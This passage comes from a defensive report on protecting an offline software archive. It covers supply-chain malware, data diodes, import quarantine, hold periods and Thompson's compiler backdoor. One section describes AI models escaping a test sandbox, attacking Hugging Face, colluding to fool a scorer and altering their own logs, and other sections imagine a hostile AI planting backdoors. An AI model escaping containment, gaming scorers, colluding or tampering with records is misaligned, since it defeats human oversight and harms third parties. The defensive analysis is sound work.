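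Simple comparisons would still have caught much of this. Microsoft found that many of the ChainDrop versions had no matching change in the public source code, so checking each package against its repository would have exposed them. That check would have missed the first 11, because the repository also contained the malware, but comparing each new version with the previous one would have caught them. When Likhith did this for the first infected package, keyv, only three files differed. Two were new and unreadable, the larger about 727 kilobytes, and the third was a settings file with an added instruction to run one of them during installation. In the Red Hat attack, a file of about 200 kilobytes had grown to 4.29 megabytes.

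Custodians can make that comparison without outside help because they already have the last version they accepted. They should do it without installing the package, since the ChainDrop malware ran before installation had finished. They also should not assume that a low version number means a release is old, because Likhith found that the worm had republished dozens of older versions of some packages with the malware added.

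In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) described another project whose release process attackers had used to send malware to its users. The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) covered a campaign against repositories themselves, which further weakens the assumption that public source code is the clean copy.

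Most of these attackers wanted passwords and cryptocurrency, and their worms spread as fast as they could. This made the worms conspicuous, so holding updates for a few weeks would have kept nearly all of them out of an archive. A patient attacker who steals nothing would be more like the maintainer who put a backdoor in XZ Utils. Nobody knows how many such backdoors are in public software now, and the speed at which researchers catch fast-spreading worms is weak evidence about the number.

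### What an AI attacker would change

None of these investigations attributes the tampering to an AI acting against human control. People carried out the attacks, in some cases using AI as a tool. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports Amazon's warning that generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like. The lack of any such attribution is weak evidence that no AI has planted a backdoor on its own initiative, because a well-made backdoor would be hard to find and harder to trace to its author.

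A hostile AI that programmers had been using as an assistant would have an easier way in than any of these attackers did, and it would not have to forge anything. Some attackers already pretend to be an AI assistant, presumably because they expect its changes to look routine. Unit 42 found that the TanStack attackers had forged the name of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as the author of a malicious change. A worm that spread in April added its files to victims' repositories under the same name, with a note about updating dependencies.

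An AI could also work on many projects at once. The XZ Utils attacker spent two years on one project. ChainDrop reached hundreds in an afternoon, but it put nearly identical files into all of them, so researchers who found one infected package could search for the rest. An AI could write a different backdoor for each project, in the style of the surrounding code. Copies of an AI can also cooperate without anyone arranging it, as some of OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

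This matters because custodians will often rely on agreement between sources. Suppose, for illustration, that they put the chance of a backdoor in a given supplier's compiler at 1 in 100. If two suppliers are independent, the chance that both compilers contain one is 1 in 10,000, and comparing their output is a powerful test. But suppose the same AI has been writing code for both, so that if one compiler has a backdoor, there is a 1 in 2 chance that the other does too. The chance that both have one is then 1 in 200, fifty times higher. The custodians would have something close to a single source, even if the suppliers were rival firms in different countries.

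It would help to record which AI systems contributed to each item and when, as far as suppliers can say. Two compilers written with different models are better evidence than two written with the same one, though different models may share training data and weaknesses. Software that predates capable AI assistants is better still for this purpose. It may contain human backdoors and many known flaws, but if the archive's copy really dates from that time, a present-day AI cannot have written any of it.

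The systems that import software are also targets. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left an isolated environment through the service that supplied it with software packages. They then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its models were responsible until 20 July.

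The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 AI agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised board, about 700 of which joined the attack. According to their analysis, the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The incident shows AI systems getting past a boundary meant to contain them and working together for days before the company running them understood what was happening. Forlini's account describes no attempt to plant code in software that other people would install, so this is not a known case of an AI tampering with public software.

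Like that package service, an archive's import station handles outside material on behalf of an isolated system. The agents also tampered with records of their own actions, so custodians should not rely only on logs that the station keeps about itself. They could have a person write down the hash of every incoming file on paper and check that list against the files that reach the shelf. The station's download and unpacking tools also need updates, which come from the same suppliers as everything else.

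## What does a one-way data diode stop, and what does it let through?

Because a data diode is one-way, it can bring files into an import station without giving the sender a connection back. The main users of diodes are nuclear power plants and the parts of government that handle classified information, according to *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026).

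A diode pointing into an archive would stop an attacker from getting replies or controlling anything in real time, but it would deliver a hostile file like any other. A diode pointing outward lets nothing in, so it cannot help with updates, though custodians could use it to publish hashes.

### How the hardware works

Fibre-optic network equipment normally uses two strands, one for each direction. At each end, a transmitter sends light down one strand and a detector picks up light from the other. A data diode leaves out one strand. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* describes an early version, in which a light-emitting diode sends data to a photodetector.

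Many network devices will not transmit unless they detect a signal from the other end. *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode* (Stevens, 1999), from Australia's defence research organisation, describes using an extra transceiver solely to supply that signal. Story and den Besten instead used an optical splitter, which sends part of the sender's light to the receiver and loops the rest back to the sender. They also used two ordinary converters between copper and fibre cable, and put electrical tape over the receiving converter's transmit port. The parts cost about $70 in spring 2025. Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, although the sources for that price date from 2012 to 2023.

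Stevens argues that data cannot flow backwards through the diode, even when malicious software controls the computers at both ends, as long as two conditions hold. No fibre may run from the receiver's transmit port back to the sender, and nobody may have replaced the receiver's detector with a part that can also transmit. A person can check both by inspection.

A firewall can't offer the same guarantee, because it sits on a two-way connection and relies on software to decide what may pass. An attacker who finds a flaw in that software can rewrite the rules. Administrators also misconfigure firewalls, and have to keep updating them. Chan and Zhou (2022), in *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid*, note that diodes usually contain little or no software of their own, so they seldom need patching. They add that diodes have earned the highest grade under the Common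 Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products.

A home-made diode has no certificate, which would rule it out for some users. GCSB's *Diodes*, a chapter of the New Zealand government's security manual, requires agencies to use evaluated devices for one-way gateways between networks of different classifications. An archive's custodians could reasonably care more about being able to inspect the device themselves than about a certificate.

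### Secrecy and integrity

Military diodes mostly protect secrets. An archive has few secrets, but it needs integrity, meaning that nobody can corrupt its contents. In the 1970s, researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that worked for the US Air Force, wrote one set of rules for secrecy and another for integrity, and the two sets allow data to flow in opposite directions.

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began the work on secrecy, and *The Bell and La Padula Security Model* (Rushby, 1986) restated the finished rules. Every program and file has a security level. A program may not read a file above its own level or write to a file below it. The ban on writing to lower levels stops a malicious program with access to secrets from copying them into an unclassified file. Programs that somebody has decided to trust are exempt from this ban. Otherwise, information can move up to more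 secret systems but not down, and a diode from an unclassified network to a secret one enforces this.

*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) reversed the rules to protect integrity. If i(x) is the integrity level of x, a program p may read a file f only if i(p) ≤ i(f), and may change a file g only if i(g) ≤ i(p). A program that copies data from f to g must meet both conditions, so i(g) ≤ i(p) ≤ i(f), and the data can never end up in a more trusted file than the one it came from. The rule against reading less trusted files is meant to stop indirect attacks, which Biba compares to "poison covertly placed in food". A compiler with a backdoor is such an attack, because the custodians bring it in themselves and the attacker never has to touch the archive.

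An inward diode breaks this rule by design, as does any other way of importing software from a less trusted source. Custodians who followed the rule strictly could never update the archive.

Biba also described looser policies that come closer to what custodians need. Under the "ring" policy, a program may read untrusted data but is responsible for checking it. Custodians who examine an import before accepting it are in much the same position, and their safety depends on the quality of their checks. Under the "low-water mark" policy, a program may read anything, but its own level then falls to that of the least trusted data it has read. Custodians could sensibly treat the import station this way, counting it as untrusted from the time it opens a new file until they rebuild it.

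### Testing both directions against Stuxnet

If the engineers at Natanz had received all their files through an inward diode and never used a USB drive, an infected Step 7 project would still have crossed unchanged and run when somebody opened it. The malware carried everything it needed for the sabotage, so blocking outbound traffic would not have stopped it. Its makers could also have sent updates inside later projects, though without learning whether the updates had worked. Stevens acknowledged this limit in 1999, warning that imported programs, or documents containing macros, could destroy or alter data on the receiving side.

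An inward diode would have done much more against GoldenJackal, which relied on its malware sending details of the isolated computer back out.

An outward diode at Natanz would have let the plant send instrument readings to an office network while blocking any data coming back. Chan and Zhou discuss this arrangement for power grids, where it stops compromised machines on newer, more open networks from sending false commands to old control equipment. But the engineers at Natanz would still have needed another way to bring in programs and settings, and Stuxnet could have entered that way.

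An archive could use an outward diode to send out a list of hashes without opening a way in, and outsiders would check the hashes against their own copies of the same files. Custodians would still have to compute the hashes on a clean machine. A diode may also be more equipment than the job needs, because a SHA-256 hash of the whole list is only 64 characters long, and a custodian could print it and carry the page out.

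Fitting both an inward and an outward diode to the same machine would be a mistake, because together they make a two-way connection. Arnold (2016), in the US Army report *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks*, notes that industry uses pairs of diodes, on the grounds that the entry and exit points are separate and staff can control each one tightly. That may be enough for streaming video out of a secure network, but against a hostile AI that controls the computers outside, it would lose the main benefit of the diode. Chan and Zhou also doubt that a diode with an added reverse channel keeps its advantage over a firewall. If an archive needs traffic both ways, the inward diode should end at the import station, and the outward one should start from a machine with no connection to that station.

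### How often do files arrive complete?

On an ordinary network, the receiver acknowledges the packets (the small pieces into which the sender divides a file), and the sender repeats any that went missing. A diode blocks these acknowledgements, so the sender can't tell which packets to repeat. To measure the effect, Story and den Besten sent 125 megabytes of random data through their $70 diode 10,000 times for each combination of settings, and compared the hashes of the sent and received data.

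With netcat, a basic tool that comes with Ubuntu Linux, only 93.89% of transfers succeeded. The fibre rarely caused the failures. In tests with a simple custom program on Linux, 99.99% of packet loss happened because the receiving program processed data too slowly. By default, Linux gives a program a 213-kilobyte buffer for arriving packets. At one gigabit per second, the buffer fills in about 1.7 milliseconds, and if the program pauses for longer than that to write to disk, packets are lost. The remedy is to have one part of the program read from the network while another writes to disk. With this change and a limit of 500 megabits per second, the simple program completed all 10,000 transfers without sending any extra data.

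Slowing the sender down does not always help a receiver that cannot keep up, although Stevens had recommended it. When Story and den Besten tested a receiver that alternated between reading and writing in a single thread, 99.61% of transfers succeeded at full speed, but only 32.62% did when the sender was slowed to 500 megabits per second. Custodians would need to test the exact equipment and settings they plan to use.

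Sending extra data can make up for remaining losses. UDPcast and lidi (from the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI) add repair data that the receiver can use to reconstruct missing packets. Story and den Besten's own program, pydiode, can send everything twice. The last column of the table is calculated for a 100-gigabyte import, 800 times the size of a test transfer, assuming that each 125-megabyte piece succeeds or fails independently.

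| Program | Setting | Test transfers that succeeded | Implied chance that 100 GB arrives complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | No options available | 93.89% | Practically zero |
| lidi | 2% repair data (the default) | 99.29% | 0.3% |
| lidi | 25% repair data | 99.95% | 67% |
| lidi | 50% repair data | 100% | 79% or more |
| UDPcast | 32 repair packets for every 128 data packets, at 500 or 750 megabits per second | 100% | 79% or more |
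| pydiode | Everything sent once, at full speed | 99.62% | 5% |
| pydiode | Everything sent twice | 100% | 79% or more |

The figure of 79% reflects a failure rate that even a perfect score cannot rule out. Ten thousand successes in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a transfer of 800 pieces would have at least one failure about a fifth of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but it would still be prudent to divide a large import into numbered pieces, each with its own hash, so that one failure does not spoil the whole transfer.

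Sending everything twice can also help much less than it seems to. Suppose the sender divides a 100-gigabyte file into about 71 million packets of 1,400 bytes, and one packet in a million is lost. The receiver will be missing about 71 packets. If the sender transmits every packet twice and losses are independent, the chance of losing both copies of a given packet is one in a million million, and the expected number of missing packets falls to about 0.00007.

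But Story and den Besten found that losses cluster, even the rare ones (about one packet in 50 million) that were unrelated to a slow receiver. Trials with these rare losses dropped between one and 109 packets, and when a trial dropped several, they were next to each other or close together. If the sender transmits each packet and then its copy straight afterwards, a run of 100 lost packets wipes out both copies of about 50. With runs that long, the expected number missing is back to about 71, so sending a second copy barely helps.

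The copies therefore need to be far apart. By default, pydiode sends 100 packets and then repeats all 100, so it can survive the loss of up to 100 in a row. Archive custodians have time to leave a longer gap. They could send the whole file and then send it again, which for a 100-gigabyte file at 500 megabits per second would put about 27 minutes between the two copies of each packet.

### Checking the hash by another route

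At the end of each transfer, pydiode also sends a hash of the data for the receiver to compare with what arrived. This catches accidental losses but not tampering, because an attacker who controls the sending computer can send a hash that matches the altered file. Custodians need to get the hash by another route, such as on paper from the supplier or over the phone from someone who downloaded the file separately.

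If the hashes differ, the receiving computer cannot request the file again, so a person has to. Stevens's prototype numbered each transmission so that staff on the receiving side could tell what was missing. They would then give the sender a list of the missing pieces by non-electronic means, because an electronic reply could become a hidden channel. Even a handwritten list can leak a little information, because malware on the receiving computer could control which pieces are reported missing. To prevent that, the custodian could tell the sender only that the transfer failed and have the whole file sent again.

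### Diodes compared with discs

The older method is to copy files to a disc and carry it across by hand. Arnold reports that this is often the standard way of moving data between military networks, although it is slow, prone to human error and insecure in practice. Arnold also reports that diodes need the receiver to be running whenever data arrives, cannot guarantee delivery, and are incompatible between companies. But the report was about moving large volumes of time-sensitive data, whereas a slow method can be adequate for an archive that takes in new material a few times a year.

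Write-once discs probably suit the archive itself better than a diode. Custodians can reread a disc that does not read properly the first time, so lost packets are not a problem. The disc is also a permanent record of exactly what came in. An attacker who controls the sending computer gets only one delivery with a disc, whereas a diode that is always on lets them try one attack after another against the receiving software, without needing to see the results. For transfers of classified data, Electronic Design describes a further step called finalising, which locks any unused space on the disc so that nobody can add to it.

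With a diode, nobody has to carry a package into the room, and the receiving computer handles a plain stream of packets instead of a file system and a disc drive with its own firmware. That makes a diode attractive for the earlier and more frequent step, moving files from the computer that downloads them to the import station. Custodians could switch that link on only for scheduled transfers, then use discs to take accepted material from the import station to the shelf.

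### Where the protection can still fail

The diode delivers whatever the sender transmits, so an attacker can first reach the software that receives it. The programs that passed the reliability tests differ greatly in how much code a reviewer would have to read. Story and den Besten count 1,887 lines for pydiode, 7,709 for UDPcast and 3,592 for lidi, but lidi also depends on 887,355 lines from other projects. These counts exclude the operating system, and pydiode also needs Python installed. Commercial diodes often run more software at each end. Chan and Zhou describe programs that imitate two-way communication, because much industrial equipment will not send data without it.

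The operating system is a real concern. When Story and den Besten ran long tests on Mac minis, three of the machines repeatedly crashed, some while sending and some while receiving, and they suspect a bug in the core of the operating system. A crash is not a break-in, but attackers look for bugs in exactly this kind of code. The receiving program should therefore do as little as possible. It could write the incoming bytes to disk and leave all unpacking and opening to another machine. (The working core of the simple test program was only 44 lines long, though it had no protection against lost packets.)

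People can also undo the guarantee by accident. A technician trying to fix a fault might add the missing fibre, which would turn the diode back into an ordinary two-way connection. Nobody may notice, because files would keep arriving as before. Stevens advised physically protecting a diode so that nobody could reconfigure or bypass it.

A second cable can also create a two-way route around the diode. In the experiments, an ordinary network cable connected the sending and receiving computers so that one could control the other and automate the tests, and both were on the campus network. This was harmless in a study of packet loss, but a similar cable left in an archive for maintenance would give an attacker that route. Before each import, custodians should trace every cable on the receiving machine by hand, and the machine they choose should have no wireless hardware.

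## What should happen to new material before it enters the archive?

Custodians should treat every file that reaches the import station as compromised until they have checked it. Google's security business Mandiant gives companies the same advice about their own backups. *Isolated Recovery Environments* (Rye, 2025) describes a separate set of machines for rebuilding after an attack. Backups enter through a staging area, where staff compare hashes, scan for malware and check each backup against earlier known-good ones before writing it to storage that nobody can alter.

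An archive's custodians import software that strangers wrote, so they need more steps than those companies, which are checking copies of their own data. Suppose the custodians want a new release of a compiler, which comes as source code, a ready-to-run program and a PDF manual. The procedure below would stop most tampering in transit, most known malware and nearly all the fast-spreading attacks of recent years, but a patient attacker inside the compiler project could still get a backdoor through every step.

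### The request

Before a download, one custodian writes down which release they want, why the archive's present compiler is not good enough, and what other software the new compiler needs. A second custodian approves or refuses the request. Logiq, a consultancy that works on isolated systems, describes the same basic process, in which staff check each transfer against set rules, use an authorised route, and keep a record that can be audited later.

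This step mainly prevents imports that nobody needs, such as a release that only adds support for processors the archive doesn't have. It also lets a colleague question an import that somebody wants because of an alarming message. But a compiler file may be unsafe even when there is a good reason to import it.

The list of other software matters because a package that a script depends on can change after the script is reviewed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack that researchers at the company SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026, using a script that named a package without specifying a version. When a reviewer read the script, the package was harmless or did not exist yet, so even a careful reviewer could not have caught the attack. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the script would fetch it the next time somebody ran it.

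Custodians should specify the exact version of everything the compiler needs and import the whole set together. On an offline machine, a missing package would only stop the compiler from working, but people in the middle of a recovery would then be tempted to get the package from wherever they could.

### Two copies and their hashes

Two custodians then obtain the compiler separately. One might download it from the project's website, while the other asks a university abroad to post a disc. They hash both copies and check that the results match each other and the hash the project published, which they get by a third route, such as a phone call.

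Comparing copies from different routes exposes an attacker who controls only one of them, as with Flame's false Windows updates, but it misses anything harmful that was already in the genuine release. Sites that mirror a software collection can also copy its malware. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports finding over 4,500 malicious packages on the major mirrors of PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Matching copies from two mirrors can show that nobody altered the file on its way to the custodians, but they are not independent evidence that the file is safe.

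If the hashes differ, the custodians should stop the import, keep both copies and find out what happened, because the mismatch may be the only sign they get that somebody is interfering. They should not fetch a third copy and go with the majority. The Australian government's security manual has a similar rule for data that people carry into a system by hand. Under *ISM-1778*, anything that fails a check stays in quarantine until someone has reviewed it and decided whether to release it.

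### Converting documents and images

The manual is a PDF, which can contain scripts, fonts and other files, any of which might exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a design pattern for importing such files safely. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from Glasswall, which sells conversion software, describes the method as converting complex files into simple ones, removing any active content, and using hardware to check both the structure and the meaning of the result.

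Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes a three-step process. One machine takes the document apart and writes out its contents as plain structured text, with each image as a bitmap (a grid of coloured dots). A second device checks these files using a chip with circuits configured for the task, which gives malware much less to attack than an ordinary computer would. A third machine then builds a new document that looks the same as the original.

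Bitmaps are safe because they are easy to check. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 dots, with three bytes per dot, is exactly 3,000,000 bytes, and every possible byte is a valid shade, so the checker only has to confirm the dimensions and count the bytes. If the original PDF contained an exploit, it may well take over the converting machine, but that machine can still only send on dots and plain text. Custodians should wipe it afterwards.

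False information remains after a file is converted. If someone has changed a voltage in a circuit diagram, or a command that the manual tells readers to type, the converted version will still show the wrong one. Custodians can compare the new manual with the previous edition and ask why any safety limit or command has changed.

Custodians can convert documents and discard the original bytes because readers only need the words and pictures. They can't do that with the compiler, because a program consists entirely of active content and removing it would leave nothing to run. A converter that rewrote the program but kept everything it did would also keep the backdoor, and the result would no longer match the project's hash or signature.

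Source code falls somewhere in between. A simple checker can confirm that a file contains only ordinary visible characters, but it cannot determine whether the code is malicious.

In 2026 the NCSC published new guidance on moving data between systems with different levels of trust. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the agency is gradually replacing its original import pattern. The new approach treats an import as a series of steps, each adding some confidence in the data. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against relying on a single device between two networks to remove the risk. It is written for organisations facing attackers who can obtain exploits for unknown flaws and combine several of them, and people running an archive should assume they face the same kind of attacker.

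### Scanning

The custodians now scan the compiler with several malware scanners, on a machine they will wipe afterwards. Australia's *ISM-0657* requires a scan for malicious and active content whenever people import data by hand. Scanning is good at finding known malware that has infected a file.

An archive can use much more sensitive malware detector settings than a public software collection because it imports far fewer items. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), researchers ran a detector on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days, with settings meant to flag only 0.1% of harmless packages. Each day, it found about 2.5 malicious packages and gave about two false alarms. For the 1,596 packages used by one company, the researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, which produced only 1.24 false alarms a day. At the same 10% rate, an archive that imported 60 items a year would have about six false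 alarms to investigate annually.

No scanner setting solves the underlying problem, however. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) points out that malicious and harmless packages use the same operating system functions, so a scanner's makers have to infer intent from behaviour that could be innocent. This is especially hard with a compiler, because its normal job is to read source code and write programs, and a compiler with a backdoor does the same but adds malicious code to the programs it writes.

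### A trial run

Next, the custodians install the compiler on a machine that they will wipe or destroy afterwards. Similarly, restored systems in Rye's design start in a quarantine network, where they cannot communicate with each other and staff control them only through a direct console.

Installation alone exposes most ordinary malware. Of the malicious packages examined in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94.4% attacked during installation and another 4.2% when a program loaded them. The custodians should record every file the installer changes and every attempt to contact another computer, then examine the disk from a clean machine. They should also use the new compiler to build programs already in the archive and check that these still work. Repeating the trial with the computer's clock set several years ahead takes little extra work and may expose malware set to activate on a later date.

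Those percentages come from malware written to hit whoever installed it. A backdoor meant for an archive would probably be more selective, perhaps acting only under particular conditions, as Stuxnet and the XZ backdoor did. For example, a compromised compiler could work normally until someone used it to build a login program. A clean trial is therefore good evidence against crude malware but only weak evidence against a targeted attack.

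### How long should the hold be?

After the trial, the custodians keep the compiler in quarantine to give others time to find what they themselves missed. Programmers have recently adopted the same idea, called a "dependency cooldown", in which they don't install a new version of a package until it has been public for a minimum time. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, looked at ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week.

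Later measurements also favour about a week. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day hold would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day hold would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown. Tassio (2026) recommends eight days, based on detection times from GitHub's database of security warnings. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that 64.3% of the configurations with a general delay already used seven days.

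Older and less conspicuous attacks lasted much longer. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) covers malicious packages published between 2015 and 2019, which were available for an average of 209 days (median 67, maximum 1,216) before anyone publicly reported them. At least half would have outlasted a 30-day hold. Many attackers at the time used names similar to those of popular packages, and fewer people were likely to notice such a package than a hijacked version of a popular one. Even recently, a package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads, according to *CHASE* (2026).

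The table compares three possible holds with the time each attack went undiscovered. It includes fast16, old malware designed to sabotage engineering calculations. "Yes" means the hold would have lasted until the attack was discovered.

| Case | First known appearance to public discovery | 30 days | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious Axios versions | About three hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
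| XZ Utils | About five weeks | No | Yes | Yes |
| SolarWinds | About nine months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stuxnet, from its earliest 1.x version | About a year | No | Borderline | Yes |
| Flame's forged certificate | Over two years | No | No | No |
| Stuxnet 0.5 | About three years or more | No | No | No |
| Password-stealing PyPI package | Three years and eight months | No | No | No |
| fast16 | About twenty years | No | No | No |

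A 30-day hold would have stopped only the Axios attack, missing XZ by less than a week. A one-year hold would also have stopped XZ and SolarWinds. A two-year hold would have made a clear further difference only for the later Stuxnet versions, and the archive's software would have been another year older. One year therefore seems a reasonable default for compilers, operating systems and anything else that a rebuild depends on, although eight cases are far too few to be sure.

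The custodians should count the holding period from the day they received the file, because counting from another date can end the hold too early. *Package managers need to cool down* gives an example from Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update tool. For one type of software, Dependabot measures a version's age from the last change to its code, so a version released yesterday passes a seven-day hold if that change was made 100 days ago.

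### Why the table is too optimistic

The table can include only attacks that somebody has found. Suppose attackers planted 100 backdoors in January 2025, researchers found 40 of them within a month, and the other 60 were still hidden in December 2026. A table drawn up that December would list the 40 and give a median discovery time of less than a month. The true median would be at least 23 months, and nobody could calculate it yet. Fast16 would have been missing from any such table for nearly two decades.

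Waiting also works only if people outside are examining the new material. Freund found the XZ backdoor because other people were already running the new version. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers. This moral objection is weak here, because one archive makes no real difference to the number of early users. The need for outside scrutiny is a stronger concern, because a year's wait gives much more protection for a compiler with millions of users than for pump controller firmware used by 200 waterworks.

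The people who find a problem must also be able to warn the custodians. Even in normal times, warnings can take months to reach some databases. *IntelliRadar* (2024) describes a system that gathers reports from many sources. It recorded 6,340 malicious npm packages more than 100 days before the security company Snyk's database did. Custodians who relied on Snyk's database could have released a file months after others knew it was malicious.

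A hostile AI could make the search for flaws much harder by discrediting researchers, flooding them with false reports or blocking their messages. The search might nearly stop if the authorities shut down the networks during containment. From then on, time in quarantine should not count towards the hold. If the networks went down four months into a one-year hold, the custodians should record four months of scrutiny, however long the disc stays in quarantine afterwards.

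### The second check and release

When the hold ends, the custodians compute the compiler's hash again and compare it with the one they wrote on paper when the compiler arrived. They rescan the file with up-to-date scanners, look for warnings in several databases, and check that nobody has revoked the signing certificate. They also download the same release again. If the new copy differs, somebody has replaced the file without changing the version number, and the custodians need to know why.

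These checks catch any problem that became public during the hold and any change to the stored copy. They miss a backdoor that is still secret. If the compiler passes, two custodians sign the record and copy the files to a write-once disc for the archive.

Staff should store the record with the disc, because passing so many checks could encourage people to trust the backup too much, a problem that *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* describes as "backup over-trust". The review does not estimate how often people make that mistake, but it identifies a related one, in which responders cannot show why they believe a restored system is safe. It recommends keeping evidence for each decision, including where the backup came from, how staff checked it for compromise and what the tests found.

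The compiler's record would list the two routes, the hashes, the scanners and their versions, the trial results, and the months of outside scrutiny. It should also list what nobody checked. Someone restoring from the archive ten years later might then choose an older compiler with a better record over the newest one. The record should also name the other software that the custodians tested with the compiler, since a clean compiler can still be incompatible with a library it needs to work with.

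### A faster route for urgent fixes

A one-year hold delays security fixes as well as attacks. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* points out that a hold applies equally to a maintainer's urgent fix and an attacker's release. The number of fixes is also likely to grow. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* tells organisations to get ready for a wave of fixes to problems that have built up over decades.

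A hold of any length also lets through ordinary programming mistakes, as Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* notes. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first release of a vulnerable npm package and the publication of its flaw. Software held for a year will therefore still need fixes later.

An archive can usually wait longer for a fix than a company can, because nobody can attack a disc on a shelf over the internet. The delay matters only if a recovery begins while the fix is in quarantine, and even then people could decide to use it early, knowing which checks were incomplete. Some fixes are still worth hurrying, such as one for a flaw that would let a surviving AI take over rebuilt machines as soon as people connected them.

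Software projects often shorten or skip the wait for urgent updates. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, moves new packages from its "unstable" collection to its "testing" one after two to ten days, depending partly on urgency. Dependabot lets security updates skip the cooldown entirely. An archive should not allow this, because an attacker can call any file a security update.

A safer fast route would shorten the hold and make the review stricter:

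1. The custodians confirm from two unconnected sources that the flaw exists, and reproduce it on a disposable machine if they can.
2. They take only the changed lines of source code, add them to the version already in the archive, and compile the result themselves. A fix may be ten lines long, while a whole new release may contain thousands of unrelated changes.
3. Two people read every changed line separately, and each must be able to explain how it fixes the flaw.
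4. The fix waits for at least eight days, which would have been enough for almost all the stolen-credential attacks that Santos-Grueiro studied.
5. The custodians label it provisional, keep the unfixed version beside it, and repeat the second check after a full year.

Each exception should cover one exact file, identified by its hash. Santos-Grueiro shows the risk of broader exceptions. The package manager pnpm has an optional rule that rejects a release if it has weaker proof of origin than an earlier one. In 2023, the maintainers of semver, a very popular package, published a security fix by hand, and the rule rejects it as a possible takeover. Many projects have sensibly exempted that single version, but 290 of the projects in the study had exempted whole packages. A project that exempted all of Axios to let in a genuine release that the rule had blocked would also have let in the attacker's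 later release.

The fast route only works if someone can read the change, so fixes to closed firmware should wait out the full hold. In the meantime, the custodians can add a printed note to the archive explaining how to avoid the flaw, for example by leaving the affected function off.

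## How can compiled software be checked when the checking tools may be compromised?

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that a compiler can add a backdoor to the programs it builds while all the source code, including the compiler's own, looks clean. A compiler produced every tool on the import station, from the malware scanners to the program that computes hashes. Custodians who read all the source and compiled it themselves would still get a backdoor if somebody had tampered with their compiler to add one.

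Custodians can guard against compromised tools by checking one compiler with another, having several people rebuild the same program, and starting again from a program short enough to read by hand. These methods need the source code, and none of them will expose a backdoor written openly into that code.

### Thompson's attack

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need the existing compiler to build the next version. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, exploited this in three steps:

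1. The attacker edits the compiler's source so that, whenever the compiler builds the login program, it adds code that accepts a second password. Anyone who read the compiler's source at this point would notice.
2. The attacker adds more code that recognises when the compiler is building a new copy of itself, and inserts both additions into that copy.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source, installs the result, and restores the original source. The source is now clean, but anyone who compiles it with the installed compiler gets a new compiler containing both additions.

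Compilers pass on harmless information in the same way. Suppose a programmer wants the C language to accept "\v" for the vertical tab, character number 11. The first version of the compiler's source that supports "\v" has to contain the number 11. After compiling and installing that version, the programmer can replace the number in the source with "\v", because the installed compiler already turns "\v" into 11. Later compilers will do the same, although the number no longer appears in the source.

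*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) traces the idea to a 1974 security review by Paul Karger and Roger Schell, ten years before Thompson's lecture. Wheeler adds that Thompson successfully tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, and altered the tool for displaying a compiled program's instructions so that it hid the extra code.

According to Wheeler, nobody ever detected the backdoor. *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, reports instead that a colleague noticed the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. If that is right, a small programming mistake that a more careful attacker might have avoided exposed the backdoor, much as wasted processing time exposed the one in XZ Utils.

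Ordinary checks are weak against this attack. Tests are unlikely to trigger the backdoor, and recompiling the compiler with itself copies the backdoor into the new version. Reading the compiled instructions would work in principle if the tool displaying them were not compromised, but an industrial compiler is far too large to check this way. Criminals have already used a cruder version of the attack in a virus, found by researchers in 2009, that altered installed copies of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they built.

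### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, uses an unrelated compiler, T, to check the suspect compiler, S. The source code of S is s, and c(s, T) is the program that T produces from s.

1. Compile s with T. The result is a new compiler, X = c(s, T).
2. Compile s again, this time with X. The result is Y = c(s, X).
3. Compare Y with S, bit for bit.

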